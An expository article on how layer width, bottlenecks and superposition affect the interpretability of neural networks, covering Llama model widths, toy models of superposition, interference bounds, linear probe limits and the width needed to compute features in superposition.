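# How layer width and bottlenecks affect the interpretability of neural networks

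## The widths of a network and what it means to read one

The width of a layer in a neural network is the number of values it holds at once. Interpretability research tries to explain how a network arrives at its output from those values and the weights that connect one layer to the next. A common argument is that a network has more concepts to represent than its layers have room for, so several concepts share the same units, which makes the units hard to read, and that wider layers would help. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a very large number of human-relevant concepts as "smeared" across a limited number of neurons. The argument is plausible but imprecise, because "width" can mean at least four different numbers in the same model, and "readable" covers several properties that do not always change together.

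### From a layer to a transformer block

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights and then applies a nonlinear function to each result separately. Each neuron in the layer computes one weighted sum of the inputs and applies the function to it, producing a single number called the neuron's activation. ReLU, the simplest common function, turns negative sums into zero. The activations of all the neurons in a layer form its activation vector. Researchers treat this vector as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, which is why they often describe activations in terms of directions and angles.

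Today's large language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) proposed thinking of the stream as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, but the stream itself does no processing.

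The layers are grouped into blocks, and each block adds to the stream twice. First, attention heads copy information from the streams of other tokens into the stream of the current one. Then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the stream after a block as the sum of the stream before it, the attention output and the MLP output. Because blocks only add to the stream, a layer can remove earlier information only by adding its negative.

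The neurons are in the MLP. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, gives the MLP's formula as max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. Here x is the token's stream, a vector of 512 numbers. The matrix W₁ expands it to 2,048 numbers, the max is ReLU, and W₂ brings the 2,048 activations back down to 512 so that the block can add the result to the stream (b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets). Each neuron has 512 weights for reading, which determine how strongly it fires on a given token, and 512 weights for writing, which form a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to its activation.

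Many newer models use gated neurons, which read the stream along two directions, g and u. The activation is SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. When this product is negative, the neuron writes its vector with the sign reversed. One gated neuron can therefore have two quite different uses, one for each sign, and some researchers count them separately as the neuron's "poles".

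### Four numbers that all go by "width"

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that Meta released in July 2024, is old but convenient as an example because several of the experiments on neurons use it. According to Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 32 blocks, a residual width (the number of dimensions of the stream) of 4,096, and a hidden width (the number of neurons in one MLP) of 14,336. The ratio of hidden width to residual width is 3.5. Each block has 32 attention heads with a head dimension of 128, so whatever a head copies from one token to another has to fit into 128 numbers.

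Other Llama models combine these numbers differently, going by Meta's report and the configurations that *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists:

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual width | 2,048 | 3,072 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Hidden width | 8,192 | 8,192 | 14,336 | 53,248 |
| Ratio of hidden to residual width | 4 | 2.67 | 3.5 | 3.25 |
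| Head dimension | 64 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Blocks | 16 | 28 | 32 | 126 |
| Neurons in all blocks | 131,072 | 229,376 | 458,752 | 6,709,248 |
| Neurons per residual dimension | 64 | 75 | 112 | 410 |

The 3B model's residual stream is 1.5 times as wide as the 1B model's, but each of its MLPs has the same number of neurons, so whether it is the wider model depends on which width is meant. The names are also confusing, because configuration files usually call the residual width the "hidden size" and the hidden width the "intermediate size". The term "hidden dimension" in a paper may well refer to the width of the residual stream.

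The classic ratio of MLP width to model width is four, as in the original transformer. Gated neurons are one reason the ratio has changed. A gated MLP needs three weight matrices instead of two, so the parameter formula in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) multiplies the product of the two widths by three. A gated MLP with a ratio of 8/3, which the 3B model uses, has as many weights as an ungated one with a ratio of four.

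The table's last row matters more for interpretability than the ratio does, because all the blocks share one residual stream and so all the model's neurons must share its dimensions. The 405B model has almost fifteen times as many neurons as the 8B model but only four times the residual width, so its stream is much wider but has fewer dimensions per neuron. A bottleneck is a point where information must pass through fewer dimensions than the parts on either side of it have, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues expected activations at such points to be unusually hard to interpret. By that definition, the residual stream and each attention head are bottlenecks, while the MLP's hidden layer is an expansion. Doubling the hidden width of Llama 3.1 8B to 28,672 would add neurons without widening either bottleneck.

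### Features, circuits and dictionaries

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". The usual model treats each feature as a direction in activation space, and the activation vector as a sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three and is written with one of them in mind, which defines a feature partly in terms of width, as a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote its own neuron.

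A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model with a polysemantic neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, so if a layer of that width represents more features, some of their directions must overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up traces of the others, an error called interference.

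Superposition is a property of a space, while polysemanticity is a property of a single unit, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The residual stream, for example, can hold features in superposition even though it has no neurons. If one rotated the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would behave identically, so there is no reason to expect its individual axes to be meaningful. A neuron can also be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats superposition as one of several possible explanations for polysemantic neurons.

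A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable part of the computation, such as making a verb agree with its subject. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on a model's activations, that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that these directions are the model's features. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions on an MLP of 512 neurons, and focused on one with 4,096.

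### Three ways to measure readability

Most studies start with single neurons. A person or a language model looks at the texts on which a neuron fires most strongly and tries to identify what they have in common. Early results were poor. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* recalls that the median neuron in the small model Bricken and colleagues studied scored 0 on a 14-point rubric. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in October 2026 that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the much larger Qwen3-32B have one main job. The two figures come from different models and tools, so they do not measure a trend. Cammarata also concedes that the percentage depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as "one thing".

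A stricter test uses the description to predict the neuron's behavior. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave written descriptions of neurons to a judge model, which could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which is not a hard test. They also had a model simulate the neuron's activations token by token, in the range where it fires strongly. The simulated values recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. This result is more informative than the judge's accuracy because it depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron.

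Whether a neuron looks polysemantic can also depend on whether one reads its inputs or its outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John" to the residual stream.

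Circuit size is a different kind of measure. It asks how many parts one has to look at to account for a given behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on that preference, kept the top ones as the circuit and froze all the others at their average activations. A circuit is faithful if the preference survives this treatment. It is complete if the preference disappears when one freezes the circuit instead and lets everything else run. About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both counts, out of 458,752 at each token position. (The count treats the same neuron at two positions as two.)

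The same experiment shows how much circuit size depends on the choice of unit. When Arora and colleagues used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the projection back to 4,096 dimensions, the circuits in the same network were about 100 times larger. They attribute this to the nonlinear function, which acts on each neuron separately and so makes the neuron axes special, while the output axes are arbitrary. Comparing two designs by circuit size is therefore of little use unless both counts use the same kind of unit.

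A third approach evaluates a learned dictionary of features instead of the network's native units. For Bricken and colleagues, a good dictionary is one where a person can say when each feature is active and what it does downstream, and where the features together account for a large part of what the layer does. These criteria are sensible, but the scores researchers compute in practice can be misleading. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that on several common evaluations, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary contains the network's own features.

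A design change can improve one of these measures and worsen another. For example, widening a layer may replace one neuron for cars with many neurons for particular kinds of car, a pattern Cammarata reports in image networks of different sizes. Each new neuron may be easier to describe, but a circuit that handles cars in general then includes more neurons. The quality of a layer's dictionary may not match either measure, since a layer whose neurons are hopeless to interpret individually can still yield a good dictionary. Bricken and colleagues built theirs for this situation.

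In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons each of 23 open language models must keep on a token to prevent its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons that must be kept falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number grows about twentyfold. The largest model is therefore cleaner when measured by share. But the number seems a better guide to inspectability, meaning how much of the computation a person or tool can read and check for a given effort, because somebody has to read each of those neurons.

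### The argument in five steps

With these terms, the case for wider layers looks like this:

1. Networks learn more features than their layers have dimensions.
2. The shortage makes features share dimensions.
3. Sharing makes the parts of the network unreadable.
4. More width relieves the shortage.
5. The gain in readability is worth what the width costs in compute and capability.

Many authors now assume that models have far more features than hidden dimensions and therefore rely on superposition. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026), a paper about the damage that fine-tuning does, starts from this premise. The assumption is reasonable, but nobody has established it by counting, because the features of a trained network are usually unknown.

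Even if step 1 holds, step 2 also requires the features to be sparse, meaning rarely active. A network with fewer dimensions than features can instead leave some features out. In the small artificial networks of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, a model with five dimensions and twenty features kept only the five most important features when the features were dense, or active on most inputs. It began to pack in extra features once they were sparse, since features that are rarely active together rarely interfere.

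The possibility of leaving features out is also a problem for step 4. If a narrow network has dropped features that would have been useful, a wider one may use its extra neurons for them and end up just as crowded. Defining a feature as anything a large enough network would give its own neuron guarantees that some width would suffice for any given feature, but it doesn't specify whether that width is twice today's or a million times today's.

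Cammarata disputes the claim that a shortage of room makes a network unreadable. On this account, neurons in a smaller network represent coarser concepts rather than mixtures of unrelated ones, with one neuron for all cars where a larger network has many. If that is right, widening a layer would mostly let it make finer distinctions, and the mixed neurons that prompted the argument would need another explanation.

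## Storing more features than a layer has dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown features by training very small networks on artificial inputs whose features they had chosen. They could then compare the features each network stored with the full set of features in its inputs.

### The toy model

Each input is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n numbers into m and then tries to reconstruct them:

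h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W assigns each feature i a direction Wᵢ in the m-dimensional space. To estimate feature i, the readout takes the dot product of h with the same Wᵢ, adds a bias and applies ReLU. The model applies no nonlinearity to h itself, so the m dimensions resemble a residual stream more than the neurons of an MLP.

Training minimises the squared error (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², multiplied by an importance Iᵢ and summed over the features. The importance is larger for features that matter more for the task.

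As a baseline, Elhage and colleagues removed the ReLU. The resulting linear network never uses superposition. It keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, however sparse they are.

A ReLU reduces the error caused by overlap between features. Suppose that only feature j is active, with value 1. The readout for another feature i then receives the overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ, although the true value of feature i is zero. In the linear network, any nonzero overlap is an error, and these errors always increase the loss by more than storing an extra feature reduces it. With a ReLU, a negative overlap causes no error because the ReLU sets the output to zero. A negative bias also removes small positive overlaps, but it shrinks the real signals slightly.

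This protection weakens when several features are active at once, because their overlaps add up and also distort the active features. The sparser the features, the less often this happens. If twenty features are each independently active on 1% of inputs, about 16.5% of inputs have exactly one active feature and only 1.7% have more. The network can therefore store extra features with this added interference on only a small fraction of inputs.

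### When features share and when they don't

Elhage and colleagues mapped the possible outcomes in the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. They varied how often the features were active, from 1% of the time to always, and the importance of the second feature, from a tenth to ten times that of the first. For each combination, they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the results of the rest.

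The resulting phase diagram has three regions. The network gives the whole dimension to the first feature, gives it to the second, or stores both in opposite directions. The more unequal the two features are in importance, the sparser they have to be for the network to store both. With three features and two dimensions, the network can also give a very important third feature its own dimension while the other two share one.

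The boundaries between the regions look sharp. In a simplified calculation, the losses of the competing arrangements cross, so the best arrangement changes abruptly. Elhage and colleagues find this encouraging because it suggests that there is a regime with no superposition at all. However, in a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the bias, and found that some of the transitions are gradual. He also found a fourth outcome, in which two dense and important features point in nearly the same direction and the readout returns roughly the average of their values for both.

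### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through a version of this case that is simple enough to check by hand. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores h = f₁ − f₂ and reads the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| f₁ | f₂ | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
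| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The readout fails only when both features are active, which has probability p². A better decoder couldn't fix this, because h is zero both when the two features are active and when neither is. Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so the readout leaves a fraction p/(1 − p) of it unexplained. This is 11% when each feature is active 10% of the time and 1% when each is active 1% of the time.

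The alternative is to store f₁ alone and always report f₂ as absent. This has an expected squared error of p, compared with 2p² for sharing. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 1% its error is fifty times smaller.

A linear decoder does much worse on the same code. It has to estimate f₁ as a constant plus a multiple of h. Half of the variance of h comes from f₂, which is independent of f₁, so the best linear estimate explains exactly half of the variance of f₁. Making the features rarer doesn't help, because the signal from f₁ and the interference from f₂ become rarer at the same rate.

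The linear decoder recovers the value of f₁ badly but can detect its presence about as well as the ReLU does. The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. With p = 1%, it gives 0.51 when only f₁ is active, −0.49 when only f₂ is active and 0.01 when neither is. Setting a threshold at 0.25 therefore correctly identifies whether f₁ is present except when both features are active.

When features take a range of values, active features that share dimensions can also distort each other. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features, where the last two share a dimension. The true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the ReLU readout returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature comes out weaker than the first and the third is lost. The paper also shows that this readout is an optimal solution for a sparse autoencoder in a simplified setting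 without the usual sparsity penalty. The autoencoder then makes the same mistakes, and it recovers the features fully only when they are so sparse that they are almost never active at the same time.

### Fractions of a dimension

If the network in the two-feature example instead stores h = a·f₁ + b·f₂, the best linear decoder explains a²/(a² + b²) of the variance of f₁ and b²/(a² + b²) of the variance of f₂. These shares always add up to one, the number of dimensions, so a linear decoder can recover one feature better only if it recovers the other worse.

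Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, extend this idea to any number of features. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature has a capacity of 1 if its direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 0 if the network does not store it. Two features in opposite directions have a capacity of 1/2 each, three in a triangle have 2/3 and five in a pentagon have 2/5. The capacities cannot sum to more than m. For uncorrelated features with equal variance, Cᵢ is also the share of a feature's variance that one recovers by reading h along the feature's own direction.

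Training then has to divide a fixed amount of capacity among the features. Giving a feature more capacity lowers the loss, and at the best allocation the last bit of capacity lowers it at the same rate, λ, for every feature that shares dimensions with others. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would still lower the loss at a rate above λ once it had one. The network drops a feature if even the first bit of capacity would lower the loss at a rate below λ.

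Features share dimensions only if giving a feature more capacity has diminishing returns. If returns increase, the best allocation gives each feature a full dimension or none. Scherlis and colleagues studied a small network that approximates a weighted sum of squared features, and found that returns diminish when the features' kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis measures how much of a variable's spread comes from rare large values. A feature that is usually zero and otherwise uniform around zero has a kurtosis above 3 if it is active less than 60% of the time. If such features are active 1% of the time, all those whose importance falls within a certain range share dimensions, and the top of that range is roughly 90 times the bottom.

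The effect of increasing the layer's width m depends on the toy model. In the one Scherlis and colleagues analyse, a larger capacity budget lowers λ, so some features that shared dimensions get their own, others get a larger fraction of a dimension, and some that were previously not worth storing get a small fraction. If all n features are sparse and equally important, the network stores each with a capacity of m/n, so doubling the width doubles each feature's capacity.

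The ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues behaves differently. They trained it with 30 hidden dimensions on 400 equally important features. They report that as long as there are far more features than dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features the network learns. The average fraction of a dimension per stored feature stays the same, so the extra width does not reduce crowding until the network runs out of new features to learn. This is an example of the problem with step 4 of the argument for wider layers, in a network where the problem can be measured.

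They also derive an upper limit on the number of features, which is proportional to m for a given level of sparsity. The limit rises as features become rarer, and is almost seven times higher for features that are active 0.1% of the time than for features that are active 1% of the time. If most features of language are very rare, as seems likely, a layer of fixed width has room for a great many of them.

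The two models also group features differently. The ReLU model often forms small groups, such as pairs and triangles, that are perpendicular to one another. The quadratic model puts all the features that share dimensions in one large group. Scherlis and colleagues point out that this matters for interpretability because small groups let one choose axes along which each unit mixes only a few features, while a large group forces each unit to mix many. They expect the architecture to affect group size, which would give designers something to adjust besides width.

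### The smallest possible overlap

Even the best arrangement of directions has some overlap, and a result from 1974 called the Welch bound gives the minimum. Among n directions of length one in m dimensions, at least one pair must have an overlap of

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

or more, counting overlaps in either direction as positive. The proof takes a few lines. Write all the overlaps in an n-by-n table, with ones on the diagonal where each direction meets itself. The directions lie in only m dimensions, so the table has rank at most m, and a table of that rank with n ones on its diagonal has squared entries that sum to at least n²/m. The diagonal accounts for n of this. Spreading the rest over the n(n − 1) other entries gives an average squared overlap of (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), and the largest can't be smaller than the average.

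For 100,000 features, the bound is about 0.031 with 1,024 dimensions and 0.015 with 4,096, so quadrupling the width only halves the overlap. Once there are many more features than dimensions, adding more hardly changes the bound. Going from 100,000 to a million features in 4,096 dimensions raises it only from 0.0153 to 0.0156.

Reading features along directions other than their own does not lower the minimum average squared interference. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that the same minimum applies to every linear readout that returns each feature at its correct strength. It also reports that random directions come within 0.05% of this minimum, so a network does not need to learn a special arrangement of features to get this close.

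Trained feature directions interfere with each other slightly more than random ones. Borobia and colleagues measured 40 published matrices of feature directions, most of them from sparse autoencoders, with widths from 576 to 4,096. Their interference was 0.6% to 20% above the minimum, and always higher than that of random matrices of the same shape. It also took 4 to 40 fewer simultaneously active features than in random matrices to reach the point where no linear rule could read some feature. This limit applies to the worst feature in the worst case, and the directions in a dictionary may not be the ones the network uses. But autoencoders trained in the same way on a randomly initialised model had interference close to the minimum, so the excess seems to reflect something the model has learned. Estimates that assume random directions are probably a little optimistic.

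### Noise from many active features

Reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature, because their directions overlap. If k other features are active at full strength and all their overlaps shift the reading in the same direction, the error is k times the overlap. With 100 such features in 4,096 dimensions and an overlap of 0.015, the error is about 1.5, which is larger than the signal.

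Usually the overlaps have different signs and partly cancel. With random directions, the typical size of the noise is then about √(k/m):

| Dimensions | Minimum largest overlap, 100,000 features | Noise, 10 active | Noise, 100 active | Noise, 1,000 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 4,096 | 0.015 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| 16,384 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Halving the noise can cut errors by much more than half. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 features are active on each input, and an inspector flags a feature whenever its reading exceeds 0.7. If the noise follows a bell curve, the inspector misses about 3% of the active features in 4,096 dimensions, and fewer than 1% of the flags are false. In 1,024 dimensions, where the noise is twice as large, the inspector misses 17%, and 94% of the flags are false. Inactive features outnumber active ones by about a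 thousand to one, so even a small error rate among them can produce more false flags than correct ones. The bell curve is a reasonable approximation here. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, compared it with simulations of up to 24 active features in 64 to 512 dimensions and found close agreement when failures were rare.

However, this comparison holds the number of active features at 100. If a network four times as wide stores four times as many features, each active as rarely as before, then four times as many are active at once and the noise, √(k/m), does not change.

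### How the required width depends on the decoder

How wide does a layer have to be for someone to read back everything it stores? Shi and colleagues argue that this question has no single answer, because published widths assume different decoders and different guarantees, and many apparent conflicts disappear once one states both. The main results are as follows, for n features of which at most k are active at once, leaving out constant factors:

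| Decoder | Width | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | k² log n is enough | Small error for every combination of active features |
| One linear map, then a threshold or ReLU | at least (k²/log k) · log(n/k) | Correct yes-or-no answer for every combination |
| One linear map, random directions | k log n is enough | Small error for a given combination, with high probability |
| Sparse optimisation | k log(n/k) is enough | Exact values for every combination |

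The width a layer needs grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, but faster with k, the number of features active at once. Even a narrow layer can therefore hold an enormous number of features if few of them are active at once.

The quadratic width requirement comes from Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. To guarantee that k overlaps never add up to more than a tolerance ε, one can make each of them smaller than ε/k. Overlaps shrink only in inverse proportion to the square root of the width, so this takes a width of about (k/ε)², times a logarithm. Garg and colleagues also prove that no other choice of directions allows a much smaller width. If the layer is narrower, some probe must overlap noticeably with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, and the probe fails on an input where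 those k features are active together. Adding a bias and a threshold or ReLU does not prevent this.

Vompa's result requires fewer dimensions because it covers only one fixed combination of active features. It also draws the directions at random, so many overlaps are unlikely to share a sign and add up to a large error. For 100,000 features with 100 active, an error tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance that the random directions fail, the formula in Vompa's proof gives about 13,400 dimensions. The construction that Garg and colleagues use to cover every combination needs about 2.2 million. These are widths at which the proofs work, and smaller layers may also be enough.

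Sparse optimisation gets the cost down to roughly linear in k, even for every combination. Instead of applying a fixed formula, it searches for the smallest set of active features that would produce the observed activations. But it needs to know all the feature directions in advance, and they must satisfy conditions that random directions meet and trained ones might not. It also has to solve a new problem for every input. (All these widths are for storing features and reading them back. Computing new features from superposed ones takes more.)

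### What this means for linear probes

A linear probe is a linear map trained to predict a property from a layer's activations. Probes are popular and take little compute to train, and these results are relevant to interpreting them.

If a linear probe explains little of a feature's variance, that is only weak evidence that the feature is absent. Shi and colleagues give a general version of the one-half limit from the two-feature example. If a layer with m dimensions holds n uncorrelated features of equal variance, where n is larger than m, linear probes can explain on average at most m/n of a feature's variance. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 4%. The inspector in the example above worked with these same numbers, yet missed only 3% of active features and almost never raised a false alarm. The variance explained is low because each feature is rarely active, so most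 of the total error comes from small amounts of noise on the many inputs where the feature is inactive. For rare features, misses and false alarms are a better measure of a probe than variance explained.

A good score shows only that the probe works on the combinations of features in the test data. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July". A probe for Christmas may do well partly because December is usually also active, and it loses that help in the unusual combination. The gap between 13,400 and 2.2 million dimensions suggests how much harder it is to cover every combination than a typical one, and an inspector looking for rare failures is likely to care about the unusual ones.

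The direction that a probe finds may also differ from the direction in which the network stores the feature, so adding the probe's direction to the activations may not insert the feature. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy" whose stored directions overlap. Each can still be read perfectly if the probe for "cat" is perpendicular to the stored direction of "happy", and vice versa. They also construct a case in which every feature's probe is almost perpendicular to its own stored direction. This requires vectors of unusual length. If all the vectors have a length close to one, each probe's direction nearly coincides with the stored direction of its feature.

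Standard sparse autoencoders have the same quadratic limit as probes, because they compute each feature with one linear map and a simple nonlinear function. Vompa proposes a variant that refines its estimate over several steps, and suggests that language models may store features too densely for standard autoencoders to read, since transformers can in principle run such step-by-step decoding across their layers. Whether trained models do this is an open question. But an ordinary neuron in the next layer also applies one linear map followed by a nonlinear function, so a linear probe with a threshold can pick out any feature that such a neuron can pick out in one step. Probes would miss information that the network itself needs more than one such step to decode.

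## Why computing needs more width than storing

A layer can store a feature once it has a direction for it, but some earlier layer has to compute whether the feature is present, and part of that computation is nonlinear. For example, the feature "the word 'bank' in a text about rivers" is present only when two simpler features are present together, and no weighted sum of the two equals 1 in that case and 0 in the other three.

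Theorists usually study this problem with Boolean features, which are either 0 or 1. The network receives n features, with at most k active at once, and has to compute the logical AND of many pairs, which is 1 if both features in the pair are active and 0 otherwise.

One neuron can compute the AND of two binary features exactly, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Giving every pair of 1,000 features its own neuron takes 499,500 neurons, but if ten features are active, only 45 of those neurons are active.

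### Sharing neurons among ANDs

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed a layer that uses the idle neurons. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of its inputs are active. To find the AND of features A and B, one averages the outputs of all the neurons that receive both.

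If A and B are both active, every neuron in this group outputs at least 1. If only A is active, the group should output 0, but a neuron that also reads another active feature C still fires. The error depends on how many neurons in the group read another active feature. A wider layer reduces this error because each neuron can read a smaller share of the inputs while the group for each pair stays large enough.

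For a fixed k and a tolerance ε, a width on the order of (log n)⁸/ε² is enough for a linear map to read every AND to within ε, on every input with at most k active features. The number of pairs grows as n², so for very large n this is far fewer neurons than one per pair, but for moderate n it is more. With base-2 logarithms and all constants set to 1, including 1/ε², the formula gives about 100 million neurons for 1,000 features, which is 200 times the number of pairs. The two counts are equal at a little over 100,000 features. For a million features there are 500 billion pairs, and the formula gives 25 billion neurons, a figure that Shi and colleagues also work out. As with the storage proofs, much smaller layers may be enough.

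### How errors feed into the next step

The inputs so far have been exact, but an MLP in a transformer reads its inputs from the residual stream, with interference. In 1,024 dimensions with one active feature, a typical reading of an absent feature is off by about 0.03. A neuron that reads 1,000 absent features adds up their errors, and if the signs are random, the total is about 1, as large as the signal from an active feature.

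For inputs in superposition, the width in the theorem of Hänni and colleagues rises to √n/ε², times logarithmic factors. (Their abstract gives n^(2/3) for this case, but in the body of the paper that exponent belongs to the result for deep circuits.)

The outputs are approximate too. If another layer computes ANDs of these ANDs, it starts from noisier inputs, and the error can grow exponentially with depth. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) corrected an earlier framework for fitting many small circuits into one network, because that framework's errors grew too large over several layers. In the corrected construction, the main error comes from signals leaking from active circuits into ones that should be inactive, and each circuit can use only a small fraction of the network's neurons.

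Hänni and colleagues control the growth of errors by following each computing layer with one that rounds the values back towards 0 and 1. A network that alternates these two kinds of layer can imitate a Boolean circuit of width n and depth L with a width of about n^(2/3)·k² and a depth of 2L, since half of its layers only round. This works on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep the circuit sparse, though the published argument is only a proof sketch.

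Rounding relies on the correct values being 0 or 1, so it doesn't work for a feature such as how positive a review is, which can take values in between. It is unclear whether language models do anything similar. Hänni and colleagues mention weak evidence for this from GPT-2, a small language model whose output barely changes when its activations are changed slightly.

### Upper and lower bounds

The sharpest comparison between storing and computing comes from Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Their network receives features in superposition and has to produce a specified list of N ANDs, also in superposition, with at most two inputs active at a time. They prove two results:

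- **Upper bound.** O(√N · log N) neurons in a constant number of layers are enough to compute any such list without error. The network has O(N · (log N)²) parameters.
- **Lower bound.** The parameters must contain at least on the order of N log N bits. If the network has a constant number of square weight matrices and a constant number of bits per weight, this requires at least on the order of √(N log N) neurons.

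The construction behind the upper bound assigns each AND a random set of neurons and routes both of its inputs there. With a bias of −1, these neurons turn on only if both inputs are active. The sets overlap, so each AND also picks up weak signals from others. Averaging over each set shrinks this noise and a threshold then removes it completely, so error does not accumulate when such networks are chained to any depth. Inputs that take part in very many ANDs would cause too much overlap, so the construction handles them separately.

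The lower bound comes from counting. The weights of a network with a fixed design determine which function it computes, so different lists of ANDs need different weights. Even a fixed set of N pairs has N! possible orders, and distinguishing them takes log₂(N!) bits, or 18.5 million bits for a million ANDs. Adler and Shavit show that the bound keeps the same order of magnitude if the network may fail on a fixed fraction of the relevant inputs smaller than one half.

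The same bound applies to a network that only has to relabel N features, moving each one to an arbitrary new direction, so the argument doesn't depend on ANDs being nonlinear. The network needs the extra capacity to specify which outputs depend on which inputs. Storage doesn't require this, because almost any set of nearly perpendicular directions will do.

The following table shows what this means for particular numbers of features:

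| Features | Width to store them | Lower bound to compute them | Construction to compute them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 570 | 86 | 1,300 |
| 1 million | 860 | 1,100 | 20,000 |
| 100 million | 1,160 | 12,500 | 270,000 |
| 10 billion | 1,450 | 141,000 | 3.3 million |

The storage column gives a width at which a threshold can identify the active features, if the features have random directions and at most two are active. The lower bound assumes one square matrix of 16-bit weights. The last column is √N · log₂ N, with the unknown constant set to 1, so the real construction may need several times that width.

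For 10,000 features, the lower bound is smaller than the storage width, so it is uninformative. But from the first row to the last, the lower bound grows by a factor of about 1,600, while the storage width grows by a factor of 2.5.

With k active inputs instead of two, the construction needs on the order of k·2ᵏ·log n times as many neurons, which is infeasible if hundreds of features are active. The lower bound applies to a design that must be able to compute any list of ANDs, and a particular list may need far fewer neurons. Hänni and colleagues compute all n²/2 pairs with about √n neurons, which doesn't contradict the bound because "all pairs" is a single fixed task, so no bits are needed to specify the pairs. Much of what a language model has to learn is probably closer to an arbitrary list, since no rule determines which author wrote which book.

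### Packing the stream and packing the neurons

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, derived sharp thresholds for how wide a stored vector must be when the number of computing units is unlimited. In their setup, a separate threshold unit reads each pairwise AND from the same vector. When k is small compared with n, the required width is between 2 and 16 times k·log n, depending on how one counts errors and whether one tunes the units' thresholds.

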